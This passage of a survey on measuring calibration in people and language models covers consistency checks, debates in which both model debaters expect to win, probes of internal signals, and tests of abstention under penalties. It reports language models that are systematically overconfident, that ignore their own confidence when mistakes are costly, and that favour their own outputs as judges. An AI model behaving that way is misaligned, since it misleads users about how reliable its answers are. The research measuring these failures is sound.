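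Mistakes in marking can matter just as much. Cacioli first marked answers with a program that often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. People who checked a sample found that it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Correcting this raised Mistral 7B's measured accuracy from 43% to 56% and moved it from first to third of the four models in how informative its confidence was. Cacioli had reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, but withdrew this finding after the correction.

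### Small samples

If a person is 80% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 75 right, she may still be perfectly calibrated, because a calibrated person would get from about 72 to 88 right in most such tests.

Small samples make ECE too high on average, because chance gaps in either direction add to it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent is 50% sure of every answer. Its confidence and accuracy will differ by about 12 points on average with 10 answers, and by just over 1 point with 1,000. Dividing the answers into more bins makes the problem worse, since each bin then contains fewer answers.

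Berta and colleagues avoid this upward bias by using one part of the data to learn a correction to the agent's confidence and another part to test it. If the correction doesn't improve the agent's score on the new data, there is no evidence of miscalibration. But an imperfect correction captures only some of the error, so their estimates tend to be too low. Reporting both kinds of estimate can give a rough range for the true error.

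### Ways of asking for confidence

People and language models both tend to state their confidence in round numbers. In Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, 91.4% of the confidence ratings from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% from models that reason at length before answering. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%. When an agent uses only a few numbers, its calibration curve has only a few points, and many of its right and wrong answers receive the same confidence rating.

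Researchers can instead infer confidence from bets, as Chan and colleagues did, but people who enjoy betting on themselves will look more confident than they are. If researchers ask about ranges, they can fix the width and ask only for the probability that the range contains the answer, as Michael and colleagues did. This prevents people from giving a narrow range just to be informative.

With language models, researchers can also read the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), these probabilities, the confidence a model states, and the doubt it shows by hedging or refusing to answer are not interchangeable. A model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on another. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 points higher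 than their word probabilities for the same questions.

Word probabilities also depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five small open models had already given to questions from four collections, and measured the probability of each answer in different contexts. After the bare question, the average probability was 0.149, and the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and collection. After the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and the chance that it was right, the average was 0.732, and the models looked overconfident in all 20.

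The context also affected discrimination. The word probabilities had an average AUC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, compared with 0.702 for the models' stated confidence. Which kind of confidence appeared to be the better guide therefore depended on the context used for the word probabilities. Kim and Kang recommend measuring confidence under the prompt people will actually use, and reporting that prompt in full.

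*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that chat models are more confident in an answer they have given than in the same answer when the user gives it.

### Denial and inaction

An agent can score well on all these measures and still refuse evidence. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of each of her diagnoses and right about 70% of them, but avoids ordering scans because she doesn't want to learn of her mistakes. Her confidence matches her accuracy on the evidence she has, so a calibration curve won't show that she should have gathered more.

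A person may also deny the evidence about only one belief that she cares about. If she is 95% sure of that belief, it is false, and she is perfectly calibrated on 99 other questions, her average signed error is less than one percentage point. Researchers would have to test that belief separately, and even then a large gap between her confidence and the correct answer wouldn't show whether she was wrong because of her motives or because she had misleading evidence.

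Calibration scores usually describe an agent's confidence at one moment, not how it changes. After Kumaran and colleagues adjusted Gemma 3 12B's word probabilities, the model's first answers had an expected calibration error of 0.09 and an AUC of 0.88. Neither score showed that the model would cling to its answer when the answer was visible and overreact to criticism when it was hidden.

A model's failure to act on its confidence is just as easy to overlook. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it does. Kit's scores would be the same if she acted on all 100 of her answers without checking any.

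Servajean and Servajean tested part of this link between confidence and action by telling models that one of the two answers was risky if wrong. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks, and the other two models did so in most cases. In 23 of 27 comparisons, there was no clear change in d′, which measures how well a model tells the two kinds of sentence apart. Avoiding the risky answer at random would have lowered d′, so this suggests that the models mainly switched answers in doubtful cases. But the prompt described the risk, so the test doesn't show whether a model that doubts its answer will stop and check it without being told what is at stake.

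## Detecting the failures when the right answer is unknown

Calibration curves and Brier scores need known answers. Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 before 2040, and a doctor may never learn whether a patient who recovered really had an embolism. But researchers can still check whether an agent's answers are consistent with each other. They can also change something that shouldn't affect an answer and see whether the answer changes.

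### Consistency checks

A consistency check is a set of related questions whose answers must fit together, whatever the truth is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten such checks to language models that predict events. The model answered each question separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to match another. The table shows six of the checks, with invented answers that fail them.

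| Check | Requirement | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 50% that a bill will pass, 60% that it won't |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 50% that the bill will pass, 65% that it will become law by passing |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 30% that a party will win by five points, 25% that it will win |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 80% for A, 70% for B, 40% for both |
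| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% for A, 40% for B given A, 30% for both |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by how likely B is | 60% for A if B, 40% if not B, 50% for B, 65% for A |

Paleka and colleagues compare different kinds of violations by the sure betting loss each one would cause. In an ordinary Dutch book, someone who gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation loses £0.10 on bets that pay £1, whether or not the claim is true. Their version uses a market that adjusts its prices as people trade, which makes the loss smaller. A trader who moves a probability from p to r gains ln(r/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't.

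Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to "the bill will pass" and 0.6 to "the bill won't pass". The trader does best by moving these to about 0.4495 and 0.5505. If the bill passes, she gains

ln(0.4495/0.5) + ln(0.4495/0.4) ≈ 0.01,

and if it doesn't, she gains

ln(0.5505/0.5) + ln(0.5505/0.6) ≈ 0.01.

She makes about one cent either way. In general, if the forecaster gives p to a claim and q to its negation, the trader can guarantee herself

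−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is zero when p and q add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss 1 by the same ten points as 0.5 and 0.6, but they guarantee her nearly six cents. The pricing is stricter near 0 and 1, where ten points can separate a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-nine chance. A forecaster fails a check if the guaranteed profit is at least one cent, which leaves some room for random variation between answers.

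The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, answered questions about events from the summer of 2024. On questions from prediction markets, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 27% of the consequence checks. Some of these failures may come from badly worded questions, since a language model wrote the related questions and another model call screened them. A badly worded negation can make sensible answers look inconsistent.

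More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, but the strength of this relationship varied widely between checks. Violations of the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the market questions and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. There were few forecasters to compare, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

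Results from other studies are mixed. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Zhu and Griffiths that found incoherent probabilities in several families of models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of its models did very well on mutually exclusive outcomes and on outcomes that imply one another, but these outcomes all belonged to the same event, which may have made it easier for the models to keep their probabilities consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to forecast real events. After training, its guaranteed losses on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15% overall and by 75% for conjunctions, but rose by 46% for negations.

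### Consistent beliefs can all be false

Consistent beliefs can still be wrong. Someone using last year's railway timetable may have consistent beliefs about departures, arrivals and connections, all of them false. Similarly, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks without knowing anything. It fails the conditional check, which requires the probability of A and B to equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A, because half of 50% is 25%. Using several checks therefore makes it harder for a forecaster to pass without knowing anything.

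Making an agent consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.8 to A after careful thought and 0.4 to "not A" carelessly. The nearest consistent pair is 0.7 and 0.3. This correction lowers the total squared error whether A is true (from 0.20 to 0.18) or false (from 1.00 to 0.98). But if A is true, the squared error on A alone rises from 0.04 to 0.09, because correcting for the careless answer lowered the careful one from 0.8 to 0.7.

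Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by making them consistent with one another. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the researchers corrected for, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success with GPT-5.1, which could search the news. They generated questions related to each original question and trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind each forecast and revise the whole group. Inconsistency fell by 82–90%, depending on the measure, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. This makes sense, because the reasoning may show which of two conflicting probabilities to trust, and the probabilities alone don't.

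One of the methods compared, which used a language model with no training for the task, removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. Averaging ten separate runs of GPT-5.1 cut the violations by roughly half, which suggests that much of the inconsistency was random variation between runs.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

Consistency checks also work on two agents whose beliefs can't both be right. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate six policy motions. Each side wrote three speeches and rated its chance of winning after each one, giving its first rating before it saw its opponent's opening speech. Since one side had to win, the two chances should have added up to 100%.

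There were 60 debates in each of four set-ups.

| Set-up | Average confidence after opening speech | After closing speech | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Two copies, ratings visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

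The figures of 72.9%, 83.3% and 61.7% therefore describe only the debates between different models. Across all 240 debates, average confidence rose from 62.6% to 72.4%, and both sides ended above 75% in 32.5% of them. Both sides ended above 50% in all 60 debates between different models and in 210 of the 240 overall. (The paper gives 61.7% for this last figure instead of 87.5%, because it leaves out debates where one side was between 51% and 75% and the other was above 75%.)

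Suppose one debater ends a debate 90% confident of winning and the other ends it 80% confident. Their chances must add up to 100%, so their ratings are 70 points too high in total. The ratings alone don't show how much of that error each debater made. The first could be right, in which case the second should have said 10%, or the second could be right, in which case the first should have said 20%, or both could be wrong.

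In a single contest, both sides can be confident of winning without either having reasoned badly. Two card players with strong hands may each reasonably be 80% sure of winning, because neither can see the other's cards. The models were in a similar position when they gave their final ratings, since each had seen its own closing speech but not its opponent's. But missing information can't justify their average confidence of 83.3% over many debates. Exactly half of all debaters win, so that average is about 33 points too high, whoever won each debate.

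Debates between copies of the same model show whether that model is overconfident. Exactly one copy wins each debate, so the copies' confidence in winning should average 50%. By the end of these debates, QwQ-32B's confidence averaged 88.4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's averaged 48.8%, though each average comes from only 12 ratings.

The rise in confidence during the debates is also a sign of poor reasoning, because a debater that can expect to end up more confident should have been more confident from the start. Even models that had just read that their chance of winning was exactly 50% ended at 57.1% confidence.

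The models gave their ratings as bets, which might not be honest estimates, but under the rules that Prasad and Nguyen describe, they had no reason to exaggerate. A debater wins its opponent's bet or loses its own, so a larger bet increases what it could lose but not what it could win. Checking the ratings against verdicts would not have been much better. Six AI judges were unanimous on only 23 of the 60 debates between different models, and the panel awarded 72% of the 60 to the side opposing the motion.

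### Changing one thing at a time

A one-factor test compares two versions of a task that differ in a single respect. If the change shouldn't affect the agent's response but does, researchers can tell that something is wrong without knowing the right answer.

Researchers can change who an answer is attributed to. For example, they could show doctors diagnoses from old cases and randomly label each one as their own or a colleague's. If the doctors trust the same diagnosis more when they think it is theirs, the label is affecting their judgement. Gemma 3 12B's tendency to stick to its earlier answer disappeared when researchers attributed that answer to another model. But this test doesn't show which level of confidence is right. The doctors might trust their own diagnoses too much or their colleagues' too little.

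Researchers can also reverse a study's result while keeping its methods the same. Someone who criticises the methods only when the result is unwelcome may be in denial, but she may also have good reason to find that result surprising. Thaler's messages avoid this problem because neither version gives people a reason to trust the source more or less.

Changing the stakes should affect an agent's actions but not its confidence. If a doctor becomes less sure of a diagnosis because the treatment has become more dangerous, her wishes or fears are influencing her belief. If the danger should change her decision but doesn't, she isn't using her confidence to decide.

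Prasad and Nguyen told some models that they faced a highly skilled debater, when the opponent was a copy of the same model. These models' opening confidence averaged 63.9%, almost the same as the 64.1% for models that knew they faced a copy, although expecting a skilled opponent should have lowered it. But their confidence rose less during the debate, by 6.7 points compared with 11.1 for the models that knew.

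A test that varies a critic's reliability may accidentally also vary how forceful its warnings sound. An agent that gives way to forceful language would then appear to respect reliability. Agolli therefore proposes varying three features of a warning independently: whether it is correct, how reliable its source has been, and how assertively it is worded.

### Telling each failure from its nearest lookalike

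The table gives an observation that would help to distinguish each failure from the reasonable conduct, or the different failure, that it most resembles.

| Failure | Nearest lookalike | Observation that points to the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Well-founded confidence | Her average confidence in a set of rival answers is higher than the share of them that can be true. |
| Undetected inconsistency | The modesty of an author who expects a mistake somewhere in her book | She is also sure that all her beliefs are true together. |
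| Motivated denial | Reasonable distrust of a source | She accepts the same source when its message is welcome, though she had no more reason to expect that message. |
| Epistemic akrasia | Being unsure whether a belief is justified | She judges that the belief is unjustified and still relies on it in further reasoning. |
| Underconfidence | Caution about a costly mistake | She still thinks the claim doubtful when a mistake would cost almost nothing, although her evidence strongly supports it. |
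| Giving way too easily | Reasonable deference | She gives way even to an adviser whose record is no better than chance. |
| Failing to act on a firm belief | Not recalling the belief | She still doesn't act after a reminder, although she bets on the belief and has no good reason to wait. |

Suppose a scan shows an embolism and a doctor doesn't treat the patient. A colleague could ask her how likely she thinks an embolism is. If she says 40%, the colleague could ask how much she would have trusted the scan if it had found nothing. If she says 90%, the colleague could ask whether she would give a safer treatment. If she would, she was probably being cautious. If she agrees that she should treat the patient now but goes back to her paperwork, neither doubt nor caution explains her inaction.

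These observations are seldom conclusive. A person may refuse a small bet because she dislikes gambling, and a reminder may pressure her as well as bring the belief to mind. The test in the first row will also miss an overconfident person who has made her probabilities add up to 1. Studies of agent runs have the same problem, since an agent may write a self-criticism without relying on it anywhere else.

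### Looking for the fault in oneself

People tend to think they are less biased than others. The psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described this "bias blind spot" in 2002. In one of their studies, many participants rated their own qualities as above average. After reading that people commonly overrate themselves in this way, most of these participants still said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

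Pronin and Matthew Kugler later suggested that this happens because people judge other people's bias by their behavior but judge their own by looking inward for signs of it, and most biases leave no such signs. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that she is biased about a case. When she looks inward, she would find nothing 95% of the time if she were biased and 99% of the time if she weren't. Finding nothing should then lower her estimate only to 49%.

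People can check their own reasoning for bias by asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this strategy, which psychologists call "consider the opposite", by repeating an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty judged two conflicting studies. Telling people to ask the question at each step greatly reduced the bias, while telling them to be fair and unbiased made little difference. The strategy changes only one factor, the study's result, and people can use it without noticing that they are biased.

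Prasad and Nguyen tried something similar by asking models to think about why their opponents might win. In debates between copies of the same model, confidence then rose from 67.0% to 70.1%, about 3 points instead of 11. Each copy should win half the time on average, so the models were still about 20 points too confident. The prompt mostly stopped them from becoming more overconfident.

An agent that reviews its own work may also repeat the mistake it is looking for. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, 15 because it misunderstands a rule and 5 through carelessness. When it checks its work, it finds 4 of the careless mistakes but none of the others, because it still misunderstands the rule. An outside reviewer who finds 60% of each kind of mistake would find 12. The agent could therefore be better than the reviewer at spotting carelessness and still be a worse judge of its own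 answers.

Agolli cites evidence that language models acting as judges favour their own outputs, which is harmful when those outputs are wrong. Agolli also cites research in which models asked to review their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Agreement between several copies of a model is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because the copies share the same misunderstandings.

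### Signals inside a model

A language model's internal activity may contain information about its mistakes that doesn't appear in its self-assessment. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from this activity whether an answer was right. For Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia questions, the classifier had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 when the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true. On mathematics problems, the figures were 0.92 and 0.60.

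The classifier did best when it used the model's activity at the words that contained the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. When it used the activity at the end of the response, its AUC on the trivia questions was only 0.71.

The comparison was also uneven, because the classifier had learned from examples marked right or wrong and the model had not. The result therefore shows that the model contains the information, but not that it uses it when judging itself. Needing marked examples is a serious drawback when the right answers are unknown, because researchers have to train the classifier on other questions. Orgad and colleagues found that their classifiers worked on new datasets only when the task required similar skills.

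Even an AUC of 0.85 leaves many mistakes hard to separate from right answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that confidence signals mostly have AUCs between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong. Reducing this to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding 52% of the right answers with an AUC of 0.71, or about 28% with an AUC of 0.85.

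In a 2025 experiment that Agolli describes, Jack Lindsey tested whether models can report directly on their internal states by inserting the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and asking the model about its own state. The most capable models succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions, and Lindsey concluded that failure was still the norm. Even reliable success wouldn't show that a model can notice flaws in its own reasoning, which is a different task from detecting an inserted concept.

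### Whether stated confidence guides abstaining

An agent that knows it may be wrong can decline to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models do this when mistakes become more costly. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining earned nothing. A model with confidence c should therefore answer only if

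c − (1 − c)λ > 0, which means c > λ/(1 + λ).

The agent should be more than 50% sure when the penalty is 1, more than 91% sure when it is 10 and more than 99% sure when it is 100.

The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, stated about the same confidence whatever the penalty, as they should. But they kept answering almost every question, even when told to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

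The researchers then calculated how the models would have scored if they had followed the rule. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09, so its stated confidence contained useful information that the model hadn't used. Refusing every question would have been better still, with a score of zero. The model's confidence averaged 67% and was badly calibrated, so its failure to abstain was only part of the problem.

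*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can use confidence to decide when to abstain. The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option not to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them, mostly those on which it had been less confident, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers changed the internal activity associated with confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on as few as 7.0% when they raised it. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

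The two studies may disagree because they worded their instructions differently. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues told the models that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe, whereas Wang, Zhou and colleagues stated a penalty without explaining what it implied. Wording did affect how often Gemma abstained. When the researchers told it to abstain below a given level of confidence, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until that level reached 80%. They then tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it abstain most. With the level at 100%, 13 of the 20 made it abstain on more than 80% of questions. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained only 4% of the time.

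A model's stated confidence may be a better predictor of what it will do than of whether it is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and state their confidence, then later asked them whether to give each answer to a user or abstain. In eight comparisons using models that don't reason at length, confidence on a scale of verbal labels had an AUC 0.05 to 0.26 higher for predicting this decision than for predicting correctness. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers usually showed no such difference.

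A model could produce this result by abstaining whenever its stated confidence was low, even if that confidence were only an imperfect estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the answer probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. A model can therefore act consistently on its stated confidence even when that confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are right.
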